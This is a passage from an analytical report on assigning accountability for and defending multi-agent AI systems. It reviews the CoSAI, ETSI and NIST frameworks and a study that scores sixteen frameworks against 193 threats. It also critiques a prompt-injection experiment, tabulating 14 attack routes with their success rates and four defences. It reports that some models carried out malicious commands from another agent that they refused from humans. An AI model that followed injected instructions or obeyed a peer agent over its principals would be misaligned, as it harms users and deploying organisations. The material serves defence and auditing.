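CoSAI's central rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. Elsewhere the document states the rule as one party per activity, which is stricter. The supplier list is a single component, but approving a new supplier and backing up the list are separate activities that could reasonably have different owners.

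The framework also separates accountability from responsibility. In the usual meaning of these terms, the responsible party does the work and the accountable party answers for the result. For example, the platform provider is responsible for identity and access management, while the customer organisation is accountable for it. The framework assigns duties this way in four matrices with 17 rows in total, and every row has exactly one accountable party.

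Naming a single accountable party does not ensure that it is the right one. The platform-layer matrix makes the model provider accountable for fine-tuning and customisation, although the application developer is responsible for doing them. If the company fine-tunes a model on its old invoices and some are poisoned, the model provider is accountable but may never have seen the data.

### The prompt-injection example

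CoSAI illustrates the layers with a customer-service chatbot. An injected prompt gets past the guardrails, and the chatbot reveals personal data from a connected database. Four parties are accountable, each for something different:

- The model provider answers for the base model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The platform provider answers for the isolation between its customers, which limits how far the damage spreads.
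- The application developer answers for the guardrails, input checks and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from personal data.
- The organisation that deployed the chatbot answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may read and planning for incidents.

This fits the rule because each of the several mitigations has one owner. Single ownership also gives an investigator somewhere to start. If the organisation never classified its customers' phone numbers as personal data, the organisation is at fault. If it had declared them off limits but the chatbot could still query them, the developer's access control failed.

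The model provider's part is harder to audit. Models remain susceptible to injection to some degree, and the framework sets no limit on how susceptible a model can be before the provider has failed. A provider could describe the weakness accurately in its documentation and leave everyone else to deal with it.

An appendix lists who is responsible for the state of each kind of text that reaches the model. Responsibility depends on whether the customer rents bare servers, rents a managed platform or buys a finished application. The table below merges three kinds of agent prompt that have identical entries.

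| Text | Rented servers | Rented platform | Finished application |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's input | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| System prompt (the application's standing instructions) | Customer | Customer | Application developer |
| Retrieved documents | Customer | Shared | Application developer |
| Prompts for planning, calling tools and orchestrating steps | Customer | Agentic provider | Application developer |
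| Built-in safety prompts | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

The table doesn't make clear whether an invoice carrying an injection counts as user input, a row that includes raw data, or as a retrieved document. On a rented platform, the customer is solely responsible for one of these categories and shares responsibility for the other. The table also has no row for tool results or messages from other agents, both of which can carry an indirect injection.

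### "Shared" and "primary"

Chuvala (2026), in *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, takes the rule to mean that "Shared" is not a valid final answer, but CoSAI's own table gives that answer for retrieved documents.

One could defend "Shared" as a provisional answer for retrieved documents. In another matrix, CoSAI defines "Shared" to mean that both parties have defined, complementary obligations, and the framework's stated purpose is to break systems down into components with one accountable party. The customer has to complete that breakdown for retrieved documents.

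The expense-claims system is a good test case because the model's invented receipt rule ended up among the genuine policy passages. A team using a rented platform could make the finance department accountable for the content of the policy documents, the application developer for ensuring that the agent cannot write to the database, and the platform provider for keeping each customer's database separate. The developer would then be accountable for the invented rule. If the contract only repeated "Shared", the three parties could dispute who was accountable.

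Safety controls around tool execution raise a similar difficulty. CoSAI gives the agentic provider "primary responsibility" for them and the application developer a "supporting" one. This would satisfy the rule if "primary" meant "accountable". However, the application-layer matrix makes the developer accountable for plugins and safety systems and gives the agentic provider only a supporting role, which suggests that it does not.

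The matrix gives the better answer for the payee check in front of the bank, because a vendor of agent software doesn't know who the company's suppliers are. The vendor is better placed to guarantee that a developer can insert such a check and that no tool call can bypass it. The check and the guarantee are different mitigations, so they should have separate rows.

The rule also weakens as agents become more independent. CoSAI adapts the self-driving car scale to agents, with levels from L0 (the agent only provides information) to L5 (humans review its decisions afterwards). At L0 and L1, the user or organisation is accountable for what the agent does. At L2 and L3, where a human approves plans or supervises, accountability shifts to the application developer. At L4 and L5, the agentic provider "assumes shared accountability" with the developer, while the organisation remains accountable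 for setting the agent's boundaries.

Two parties are therefore accountable for the same behaviour at the levels where no human watches each step. CoSAI recommends that customers of L5 agents define accountability for cross-domain decisions in their contracts. It would make sense to do this at L4 too, since accountability is already shared there.

### A failure between two agents

Some failures involve no broken component. When the payment agent relies on the research agent's false note that bank details were verified, the platform has stored and delivered the text correctly, and both agents have used only permitted files.

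CoSAI requires the same governance controls for information passing between agents as for direct user data. The agentic provider is responsible for supplying controls on communication between agents, and the application developer is responsible for configuring them, but CoSAI does not name an accountable party in this passage. In a separate table of duties on agent platforms, the provider supplies communication protocols and state management for multi-agent coordination, and the customer's entry is only "Shared".

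None of these duties covers whether the note is true. If one company built all three agents, the framework still makes that company, as the application developer, accountable for the application's design, including the decision to let the payment agent rely on the notes.

The framework is harder to apply when a supplier's sales agent negotiates with the research agent, because there are now two developers, two deploying organisations and perhaps two platforms, but the matrices have only one column for each role. CoSAI acknowledges that systems crossing organisational boundaries need more coordination and expects shared responsibility to become more common in them, but it does not explain how to divide that responsibility.

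The framework's section on multi-agent security consists of an example prompt to give a language model with the framework attached, and does not itself work through such a case. The prompt is a request to assign responsibility for the boundaries, tool permissions and escalation procedures of autonomous agents used in supplier negotiations. The model's reply could be a useful first draft, but being named in a generated table does not oblige a vendor to do anything.

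A team could instead treat the connection between two agents as a component and give it its own traceability record. For the shared notes, the mitigation might be a rule that the payment agent never takes bank details from them. The head of payments engineering could own that rule, and the evidence could be a test with a planted false note. This works only for connections that somebody knows about, so it does not cover the covert coordination that Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt describe.

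### Evidence for each level of autonomy

CoSAI requires verifiable evidence for every assignment of responsibility. It distinguishes five categories of evidence: governance (policies and approvals), technical (designs and configurations), operational (logs and alerts), assessment (tests and audits) and attestation (third-party statements of compliance). For agents, each higher level of autonomy adds requirements to those of the levels below it.

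| Autonomy | The human's part | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| L0–L1 | Does the work or starts each action | A record of which tools the agent may use; standard application logs |
| L2–L3 | Approves plans (L2) or supervises (L3) | Evidence that approvals or guardrails work; logs of the agent's reasoning and of attempts to cross boundaries; override tests every quarter |
| L4–L5 | Handles exceptions (L4) or reviews decisions afterwards (L5) | Regular reviews of permissions; kill-switch tests monthly or after each deployment; full action logs, including messages between agents; tests of every escalation procedure; at L5, also continuous monitoring and quarterly red-teaming |

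The requirements for operation are stricter than those in OWASP's playbook, which includes little testing of the running system. A monthly kill-switch test is specific enough that an auditor can ask for the last twelve results.

However, the levels measure how independent an agent is, not how much harm it can do. CoSAI's example of an L5 agent is a research agent. A payment agent that needs a clerk to approve its plans would be at L2, even if it relied on the research agent's notes. The company would then have to collect less evidence about the agent that spends the money than about the one that does the research. Tests of the approval step would show that payments wait for the clerk, but not that the clerk could recognise a false note about bank details. Giving every agent in a chain the level of the most autonomous one would be safer.

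The framework's logging guidance has a similar problem. Its requirements by level make records of messages between agents mandatory only at L4, but its separate list of what agent systems should log includes them without specifying a level. A team would be wise to follow that list, since an investigator could hardly trace the false note without those records.

An audit should test a kill switch together with the alarm that alerts its operator, because testing the switch alone doesn't show whether anyone would use it in time. In CoSAI's example of an intervention scheme, an incident commander has about ten seconds to halt an agent after a safety violation. A person could do that only if software detected the violation almost immediately.

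Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap* (2026) argues that defining responsibilities is not enough without a way to prove that each party has met them. It proposes structured third-party attestation, like the SOC 2 reports in which outside auditors assess a service company's controls. CoSAI's minimum requirements already include SOC 2 reports from platform and agentic providers. The requirements for model providers include model cards (documents describing a model), information about training data, bias evaluations, red-team results and a list of software components. Model providers can write most of these themselves, so the criticism applies mainly to the model layer, on which all the other layers depend.

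### No consequences

The framework explicitly sets no consequences for failures of accountability. CoSAI leaves enforcement, liability and the duty to repair to regulation, contracts and company policy, and advises organisations to cover consequences and remedies in their vendor contracts. Under its adoption plan, organisations update those contracts in the first month of implementation, after a 30-day assessment. That timetable seems optimistic for a small customer, which may have to accept a large model provider's standard terms.

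People outside the contracts may not need to know which layer failed. One of CoSAI's examples is an airline that had to pay a customer $812.02 because its chatbot contradicted its bereavement policy. The customer didn't have to find out whether the model, the retrieved documents or the application had failed. The airline might want to know, but it could recover the money from a supplier only if its contract or the law allowed it.

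### Duties by stage instead of layer

The European standards body ETSI divides the work differently. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) sets out 13 principles across five stages of the life cycle: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The standard builds on a British code of practice and on guidelines from British and American cyber agencies, according to Wired-Gov.

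Arranging duties by stage shows when each one is due. The company can list the payee check under development and confirm it before deployment. Under end of life, it can list cancelling the payment agent's bank credential when the agent is retired, a task that is easy to miss when duties are arranged by layer. CoSAI's framework also has phases, but they describe how an organisation adopts the framework, not when it should build each mitigation.

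ETSI's standard defines three main technical roles: developers, system operators and data custodians. In an example from AI News, a financial firm that fine-tunes an open-source model to detect fraud is both a developer and a system operator. ETSI's approach deals with the problem of the poisoned invoices better than CoSAI's does, because the firm that changed the model takes on a developer's duties.

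But three roles are too few for a system with many suppliers. The firm that trained the model, the vendor of the agent software and the company that wrote the purchasing agents could all count as developers. An auditor would know which stage to check for a mitigation, but might still have to work out which firm to ask.

The joint government guidance of May 2026, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, also organises its advice by stage, from design to operation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies sort the risks into five classes: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Reed Smith's *Interagency AI agent guidance* notes that the guidance focuses on systems of several agents, each with its own model, tools, permissions and memory. The false note about bank details would fit best under structure, since it does harm only because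 one agent depends on another.

The agencies treat unclear accountability as a risk in itself. ASIS International quotes their conclusion that accountability gaps, privilege escalation, emergent behaviour and structural dependencies can interact unpredictably. For example, the agencies' procurement scenario combines outdated permissions, dependent agents and one weak tool. An audit that examined each of CoSAI's layers separately could miss this combination. But the agencies' guidance is less useful for deciding who should have prevented it, because many of the guidance's measures are addressed to two audiences.

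### NIST's unfinished overlay

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans a more formal list of controls for multi-agent systems. The list would be an overlay, which selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, and adapts them to a particular use. In August 2025, NIST released a concept paper proposing a series of AI overlays, known as COSAiS, for five uses, including multi-agent systems.

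NIST has not yet published the multi-agent overlay, even as a draft. In January 2026, NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast outcomes such as machine failures. In the outline, NIST listed the volume on single-agent and multi-agent systems last among five reports and expected to complete the series in 2027, if resources allowed. It promised drafts of the first two reports by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, a quarter that ended in June.

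NIST updated its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on 20 October, but the page still offered only the January outline. The update renamed the project COSIS because an executive order of 29 September had instructed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Multi-agent systems remained a proposed use.

In the outline, each overlay entry links a control to life-cycle stages and to a numbered attack in NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The candidate controls for predictive AI include least privilege, threat modelling by developers, and "Accountability and Traceability". The proposed format has no field for an accountable party, so a company using it with several suppliers would have to add one.

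NIST is also revising the taxonomy. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft that focuses on attacks on agentic systems, with comments open until 18 December. This should help with the agent overlay, since the current method starts from an older edition. The overlay's scope may also be too narrow, because NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes multi-agent systems as agents that work together, which does not fit a supplier's agent trying to extract the chair budget.

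NIST has not settled who should do what after an attack either. In May 2026, it held a workshop on AI incidents, attended by more than 400 participants. Its November summary, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among future work.

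## Sixteen security frameworks scored against 193 threats

NIST's overlay for agents does not exist yet, so teams that want guidance have to choose from what other bodies have published. In March 2026 Crew Scaler, a small US nonprofit, compared sixteen such documents in response to a NIST request for information. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) listed 193 threats in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* and graded each framework on each one. They audited the frameworks' texts and did not test running systems.

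### From 1,700 threats to 193

The researchers began with a technical description of modern agent systems, which fills 86 chapters and thousands of pages. It covers how agents plan, call tools, share memory and ask people for approval. One of its ten parts is about NeMo, NVIDIA's software for building AI applications.

They then had a generative AI model go through the description component by component, propose attacks, and explain why each one differed in kind from the known risks of a single model. This produced about 1,700 candidates. A reviewer with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI checked whether they were technically sound, in scope and distinct, and the team revised or removed those that were not. The abstract mentions validation by "domain experts", but the method section describes only this one person.

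The researchers then planned a literature search on each threat. In the plan, they also sorted the threats by maturity: those that attackers already use, those supported by a theoretical argument or a demonstration, and those that the researchers only expect. The searches were still under way when the paper appeared.

The researchers scored the frameworks against 193 items in nine categories. Each item is a heading, often with several detailed threats beneath it. The heading on approval workflows, for example, includes reviewers who approve everything because they get too many requests, malicious scripts that capture keystrokes to trigger an approval, and risky requests timed for when no reviewer is available. A framework could earn credit for the heading by dealing with only one of these. Crew Scaler's press release, published by TechIntelPro as *Crew Scaler Releases Agentic AI Security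 Study* (2026), counts more than 1,000 risk items, presumably the detailed threats, but the scores are for the 193 headings.

For each threat, a framework received a 1 for minimal guidance, a 2 for moderate or indirect coverage, or a 3 for a direct and specific mitigation. The scale has no zero, so a framework with nothing on a threat still received a 1.

### What 65.3% means

The researchers count a heading as covered if the framework scored 2 or 3 on it. These are the eight frameworks with the highest coverage.

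| Framework | What it is | Headings covered |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | Five documents on the security of agents | 65.3% |
| Generative AI Responsible AI Toolkit | A US Department of Defense process with seven stages and about 100 recommended tools | 62.2% |
| ATFAA/SHIELD | Nine threats and six defence strategies, by two authors at Amazon Web Services | 62.2% |
| MITRE ATLAS | A catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems | 52.8% |
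| ENISA's multilayer framework | General guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency | 50.8% |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary guidance, scored together with NIST's taxonomy of attacks | 48.7% |
| Google's approach to secure agents | Design principles for agents | 44.0% |
| GAO AI Accountability Framework | Practices and audit questions for US federal agencies | 40.9% |

OWASP's 65.3% is the share of headings on which it scored 2 or 3, which is 126 of the 193. It scored 2 on 98 of them and 3 on only 28. Its average mark was 1.798, which is 60% of the maximum but only 40% of the way from the lowest possible score to the highest. The abstract gives 2 as the lowest average one should expect, and none of the sixteen frameworks reached it.

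The abstract also states that no framework covers a majority of any single category. This can't be true. If OWASP covered no more than half of each category, it could cover at most 96 headings, not 126. The category averages also contradict the claim. In five of the nine categories, at least one framework averages above 2, which requires more 3s than 1s and means that fewer than half of the headings got a 1. The claim may be a garbled version of a figure caption, which states that no category's average across all sixteen frameworks reaches 1.6, the level at which the researchers think most frameworks offer meaningful help.

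A score of 2 is also easy to get. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the 2021 GAO framework has no specific technical controls, but it still scored 2 on 79 headings, just behind Google's approach, which places ordinary code between the model and its actions, much like the payee check in the purchasing system. ENISA's framework did better than Google's, although it dates from 2023, has no guidance on prompt injection, and would be less useful to anyone protecting the payment agent.

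### Who leads, and by how much

| Category | Headings | Highest-scoring framework | Its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-tool coupling (misusing tools by steering the model that calls them) | 21 | OWASP | 2.00 |
| Data leakage | 34 | Defence toolkit | 1.71 |
| Injection | 7 | OWASP, defence toolkit and MITRE ATLAS | 2.14 |
| Identity and provenance | 19 | OWASP | 2.16 |
| Memory poisoning | 16 | OWASP | 2.12 |
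| Non-determinism | 34 | Defence toolkit | 1.68 |
| Trust exploitation | 34 | MITRE ATLAS | 2.09 |
| Timing and monitoring | 12 | ENISA | 1.83 |
| Workflow architecture | 16 | MITRE ATLAS | 2.06 |

The researchers also ranked the frameworks by phase, assigning each category as a whole to design, development or operation. OWASP leads in design with an average of 2.054, ahead of MITRE ATLAS at 1.732. The defence toolkit leads in development with 1.929 and in operation with 1.651.

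The toolkit leads OWASP by only one point in both development and operation. In operation, OWASP averages 1.642 over the same 109 headings, which gives totals of 180 for the toolkit and 179 for OWASP. In development, the published figures imply totals of 54 and 53. The method section gives no information on who did the scoring or whether a second person graded any of the headings independently, so a one-point lead is no reason to prefer the toolkit.

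The phases are also a poor guide to when a team should build a mitigation. Memory poisoning, for instance, falls under development, although an attacker would usually poison an agent's memory while the agent is running. A team filling in the build phase of a traceability record would have to work out that phase for each mitigation.

OWASP's overall lead of 25 points over the toolkit is more robust. However, a relevant passage could come from any of five OWASP documents. OWASP's April 2025 multi-agent guide, which contains the expense-claims case, is only one of them, so a team that has used only that guide can't claim 65.3% coverage.

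### The weakest categories

Non-determinism, where the same request can lead to different behaviour on different runs, has the lowest average score across the sixteen frameworks, at 1.231. Data leakage is next lowest, at 1.340. One data leakage threat is a conversation search that matches by meaning, so an employee who types "Q3 revenue" also gets confidential layoff plans. In another, an agent displays its answer word by word, and sensitive details appear on screen before a filter can remove them.

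These averages partly reflect which frameworks the researchers chose. The Department of Defense's Responsible AI Strategy, for example, sets policy and leaves technical measures to other documents, so it scores low on almost everything and lowers the average in every category.

Nguyen and colleagues write that no framework has an established catalogue of countermeasures for non-determinism in language models. That may be right if the aim is to make a model predictable. But they also describe Google's use of fixed rules outside the model as the structural response to non-determinism, and a receipt check in ordinary code, as in the expense system, is the same kind of measure.

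Trust exploitation, third from the bottom at 1.369, may be the more worrying gap. *The Dark Side of LLMs*, which the researchers cite, reports success rates of 41.2% for direct prompt injection and 82.4% for attacks that exploited trust between agents. Some models that refused a malicious command from a human carried it out when another agent asked. The coverage scores don't reflect these differences in danger.

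### The five headings that no framework covers

All sixteen frameworks scored 1 on five headings. Three of these concern two planning methods. Monte Carlo tree search samples many possible sequences of actions and pursues the promising ones, while a hierarchical task network breaks a task into smaller tasks by set rules. Two of the three headings cover the risk that these methods produce different plans on different runs, and the other covers sensitive data leaking from the state of a tree search. A fourth heading covers attacks on efficiency settings, such as the number of steps each agent may take.

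The fifth, "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", collects threats that the researchers considered marginal or too general for the rest of the category, so it isn't surprising that no framework addresses it as a unit. But some of these threats matter. In one, an agent acts on information without checking it because it assumes another agent already has. The payment agent makes this mistake when it relies on the research agent's note about verified bank details.

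The researchers say the uncovered items most urgently need new guidance, but that seems wrong for most teams. A lack of guidance on a threat doesn't make it likely or serious, and a company buying chairs, for example, is unlikely to use tree search.

Only five headings have no coverage in any framework, so at least one framework offers moderate guidance on each of the other 188, or 97% of the list. This supports the press release's advice to combine several frameworks, although a team that did so would still have to reconcile overlapping documents and decide who builds what.

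### How the list affects the scores

AI is a reasonable way to generate a long list of threats, and a model may combine components in ways that a tired analyst would not. But using that list as the denominator of a percentage is a problem. The researchers describe the items as plausible attack vectors, which are not necessarily confirmed vulnerabilities or observed attacks.

The instructions to the model were also meant to exclude threats that NIST had already dealt with, including those in its AI Risk Management Framework and its taxonomy of attacks. The researchers then scored these same two documents against the resulting list. The exclusion was clearly incomplete, since NIST still scored well on familiar problems such as poisoned document databases, but its score of 48.7% probably understates what its guidance covers.

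A model required to explain why each threat is special to multi-agent systems will give a reason even when it has no good one. For example, capturing keystrokes to trigger an approval is an ordinary attack on a web browser. The paper's description connects it only weakly to multi-agent systems, on the grounds that an approval might affect how far other agents are trusted.

The source material also affected the scores. Some threats are specific to NVIDIA products, such as those involving the tokens that register new devices with Fleet Command, a service for managing software at remote sites. A framework can lose marks for omitting these threats, even if its reader rents a model over the internet and will never own the hardware.

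Every heading counts equally, so categories with more headings have more effect on a framework's score. Injection has 7 headings, while non-determinism and data leakage have 34 each. A framework that dealt perfectly with injection and nothing else would cover 3.6% of the list. That framework could still be more valuable to the purchasing system, whose payment agent reads invoices from strangers, than one with ten times the score.

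Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt had also compared OWASP's guide with a list of threats, but they gave a reason for each verdict. For example, they judged that the guide did not cover confusion between contexts, where a verifier agent reads a shared message board and must separate what agents in different roles have written. Readers can check that verdict against the guide and disagree. They would find it harder to dispute an average score of 2.16 for identity without seeing the 19 judgements behind it.

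Their list also gives a very different percentage. OWASP's guide covers 41% of it (7 of 17 classes) if partial coverage counts, as it does in Crew Scaler's figures. They were looking for gaps and examined one document instead of five, so neither percentage refutes the other. But quoting either without naming its list would be a mistake.

One of their classes shows that scoring a framework's text can also miss the harm a recommended measure may do. Software that cleans up or paraphrases messages between agents can suppress covert coordination, but it can also remove context that the receiving agent needs. In the purchasing system, "pay once the clerk has called the supplier" might become "pay the supplier". A framework could still earn credit for recommending such software.

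### From a framework's score to a system

OWASP's score of 65.3% doesn't measure the share of attacks that a system built with its guidance resists, or the share of necessary mitigations that the system contains. The company buying chairs could adopt all five OWASP documents and still connect the payment agent directly to the bank. Its money would be less safe from an altered invoice than that of a company that started from the Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines, which scored lowest at 6.2%, and built a payee check that no agent can bypass.

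An auditor who hears that a team "follows OWASP" has learned only which documents the team may have read. Even a design-level audit needs to establish which measures the team took from those documents and where they appear in the team's diagram.

The study is more useful as an index. A team can pick out the headings that apply to its system and look for a framework with a specific measure for each. For the shared supplier notes, this leads to a recommendation TechIntelPro lists, which is to treat messages between agents as untrusted input. The team still has to turn the recommendation into a traceability record with a specific rule, an owner and a test.

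## Prompt injection in a six-agent financial system

Developers can implement a rule such as "treat messages between agents as untrusted input" in several ways, and some work much better than others. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) compared four defences by attacking a six-agent system through 14 routes, first with each defence on its own and then with all four together. The overall attack success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%.

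The system analyses financial documents. An orchestrator divides the work among five specialist agents. The retrieval agent reads companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the code agent runs calculations, the analysis agent works from database records, and the compliance agent checks results against regulations. The fifth is an output agent. Each agent has a set of permitted tools and a list of agents that may send it messages. In the baseline, the only safeguards were the agents' system prompts, which told them to reject unauthorised requests. Paul and Nandy's slides for a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, label this baseline "no defenses", which is slightly inaccurate given those instructions.

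The attacker controls none of the agents but can write something that at least one of them reads, such as a user request, a filing, a reply from an outside service or a database record. An attack succeeds if an agent then acts outside its role, for example by leaking data or skipping a compliance check.

### The 14 routes

| Group | Route | What happens | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Instruction override | The request countermands the orchestrator's system prompt | 22% |
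| | Role impersonation | The request imitates the format of a system message | 18% |
| | Task hijacking | The request redefines the task partway through | 16% |
| Tool outputs | Document poisoning | A retrieved document contains instructions | 48% |
| | Response injection | An outside service's reply contains instructions | 44% |
| | Schema drift | A tool's output format gains a field that carries instructions | 38% |
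| | Metadata poisoning | A tool's description steers agents towards the wrong tool | 42% |
| Messages between agents | Response poisoning | A compromised agent passes instructions on in its output | 36% |
| | Context pollution | A very long message crowds out the receiver's system prompt | 28% |
| | Format mimicry | An agent's output imitates a system message | 34% |
| | Delegation manipulation | An agent requests work from agents outside the planned chain | 26% |
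| Orchestrator | Routing manipulation | The orchestrator sends a task to an unsuitable agent | 32% |
| | Result poisoning | One corrupted output spoils the combined result | 28% |
| | Termination suppression | The orchestrator fails to stop a compromised job | 24% |

Attacks through tool outputs had the highest average success rate, at 43%. The average was 31% for attacks through messages between agents, 28% for attacks on the orchestrator's coordination, and 19% for attacks through users' requests. The purchasing system would be exposed to tool-output attacks because its agents read strangers' web pages and invoices.

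Paul and Nandy used 50 payloads (attack texts) for each route, 700 in all. Two security researchers wrote the first ones by hand, templates produced variations, and the team reworked failed payloads until they got past the system prompts. The team tested each route on three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest of the three success rates. The 31.2% therefore combines the worst result for each route, and a system running on any one of the models might have had a lower rate.

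Paul and Nandy also report that 67% of agents, or four of the six, were vulnerable. These are presumably the orchestrator and the retrieval, code and analysis agents, the only ones named in the list of targets. Two attack routes could be aimed at "any" agent, but Paul and Nandy do not say whether they tried them on the compliance agent or the output agent. The omission is odd because in their opening example an injected tool response causes a compliance agent to approve everything. The 67% may therefore simply reflect which agents they attacked, and it cannot be used to estimate how many agents would fail in a system of thirty.

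### Four defences and their owners

| Defence | User's request | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Cleaning at boundaries | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

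Message signing attaches a cryptographic signature and a provenance record to every message between agents. The record lists the agent that wrote the message, the task it belongs to and the agents that contributed earlier. The receiving agent quarantines any unsigned message.

Cleaning applies three checks to whatever enters or leaves an agent. Software compares the text with the expected format, a small classifier looks for instructions in what should be data, and a length limit keeps messages from crowding out the system prompt. The classifier flags 2.3% of legitimate content. If that rate applies to each message and the errors are independent, a job with 15 messages has about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm. Paul and Nandy calculate the delay from signing and cleaning (225 milliseconds on a 4.8-second job) but not the effect of these interruptions.

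Limiting tools by role means the model does not decide which tools it may use. A gateway between the agents and their tools refuses any call outside the agent's role, so the retrieval agent can query documents but cannot run code. This blocked every observed attempt to gain extra privileges, but 34% of the attacks through tool outputs still succeeded. An injected agent can do a lot of harm with the tools its role allows. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent allowed to send email, which an attacker can induce to send confidential data in a plausible message.

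A separate monitoring agent detects anomalies by comparing message traffic with a map of permitted flows and flagging unexpected recipients, volumes or sequences. It caught 84% of the attacks on the orchestrator. The monitor runs in parallel with the job, which avoids delay, but a quick action such as a payment could finish before the alert. If the monitor uses a language model to judge message content, an attacker could try prompt injection on it too.

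Paul and Nandy do not assign owners or build phases. If one company built and ran the whole system, its traceability records could include the following entries.

| Defence | Build phase | Accountable owner | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message signing | Design, because all agents need the same message format and a way to manage keys | Head of the agent platform | Tests with an unsigned message, an altered message, and a signed message from an agent that has read an injected document |
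| Cleaning at boundaries | Development, with new tests at every release | Head of application development | Results against attacks revised to beat the filter; the share of legitimate messages it blocks |
| Tools limited by role | Design for the roles, release for the actual permissions | Head of identity and access management | The live permission list; a refused call for every forbidden pairing of agent and tool |
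| Anomaly detection | Integration and testing, to learn what normal traffic looks like; then operation | Head of security operations | Alerts from staged attacks, with the time until somebody acted |

The role limits are the easiest of these to audit because the gateway applies a fixed rule, so one refused call for each forbidden pairing is good evidence. If a vendor supplies the agent platform, the signing row should be split in two, with one row for the vendor's software and one for the developer's configuration of it, in line with CoSAI's framework.

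### Why would signing help?

A valid signature shows which agent sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not whether an attacker's text influenced the sender. If the retrieval agent follows an instruction hidden in a filing and writes a poisoned summary, its software still signs the summary with the genuine key, and the orchestrator accepts it.

Paul and Nandy argue that signing stops response poisoning because injected instructions cannot forge a signature. But their attacker controls only content, so a poisoned response would come from a genuine agent and carry a valid signature. The drop from 31% to 2.8% therefore needs another explanation. Perhaps they simulated compromised agents by putting unsigned messages directly into the channel, in which case signing would block nearly all of them. Or perhaps the receiving agents used the provenance records to distrust anything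 derived from an outside document, although the only rule Paul and Nandy describe is quarantining unsigned messages.

The figures for the routes make this more puzzling. Paul and Nandy say signing stops response poisoning, format mimicry and delegation manipulation. If it had stopped all three completely and left context pollution at 28%, the average for messages between agents would be 7%. The reported average is 2.8%, so context pollution must have fallen to about 11% or less, even though a long message can carry a valid signature as easily as a short one. Cleaning includes a length limit meant to stop context pollution and supposedly applies to every message, yet it left the group's average at 31%. Results for each route under each defence might explain this, but Paul and Nandy give only the group averages.

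Signing is still useful because it keeps an outsider from posing as the orchestrator and helps investigators trace a bad instruction to the agent that sent it. To test whether signing also protects against prompt injection, an auditor should plant the injection in a filing and let the retrieval agent write and sign the message itself.

The overall result is also inconsistent with the group figures. Averaging the groups, weighted by their number of routes, gives the published baseline of 31.2%, but it gives 3.2% for the combined defences instead of the published 4.2%. Some of the group figures are also impossible with the stated number of tests. Four routes with 50 payloads each make 200 attempts, so a group's rate should be a multiple of 0.5%, which rules out 4.6% and 1.2%. The team may have run extra attempts or averaged several runs. An auditor who receives a table like this should ask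 for the number of attempts and successes in each group.

### What 4.2% means after 50 attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt has a 4.2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.958^50, or about 12%. The attacker therefore has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, and about a 50% chance in 16. With the lower figure of 3.2%, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is about 80%.

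Real attack attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. The likely reason for the difference is that some targets fail after a few attempts while others withstand almost every attack. Attackers also repeat themselves. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection of successful attacks may contain the same attack many times.

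The 88% is therefore probably too high for an attacker who keeps sending similar payloads to the same system, though it could be too low for one who learns from each failure. Repeated attempts also give the defender a chance to notice the attack, so blocking a source after a few flagged documents is an easy mitigation.

An auditor has to work backwards from the number of failed attacks to a limit on the success rate. The estimate of 300 runs for catching the expense agent's invented rule used this reasoning. If n independent attacks all fail, setting (1 − p)^n to 5% and solving for the success rate p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 300 independent attacks all fail, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Supporting a claim of less than 0.1% takes about 3,000 failed attacks, and 50 failed attacks on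 one of Paul and Nandy's routes would only establish a rate below about 6%.

The bound applies only to the kind of attack that was tested. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents running Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. By the rule of three, that puts the success rate below about 2.3% for similar scenarios, but it provides no bound for attacks through invoices or messages between agents. Results for one model can also differ greatly between settings. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, which would suggest a success rate below 1.5%. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the 78.6% only to 57.1%.

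### Attackers who adapt

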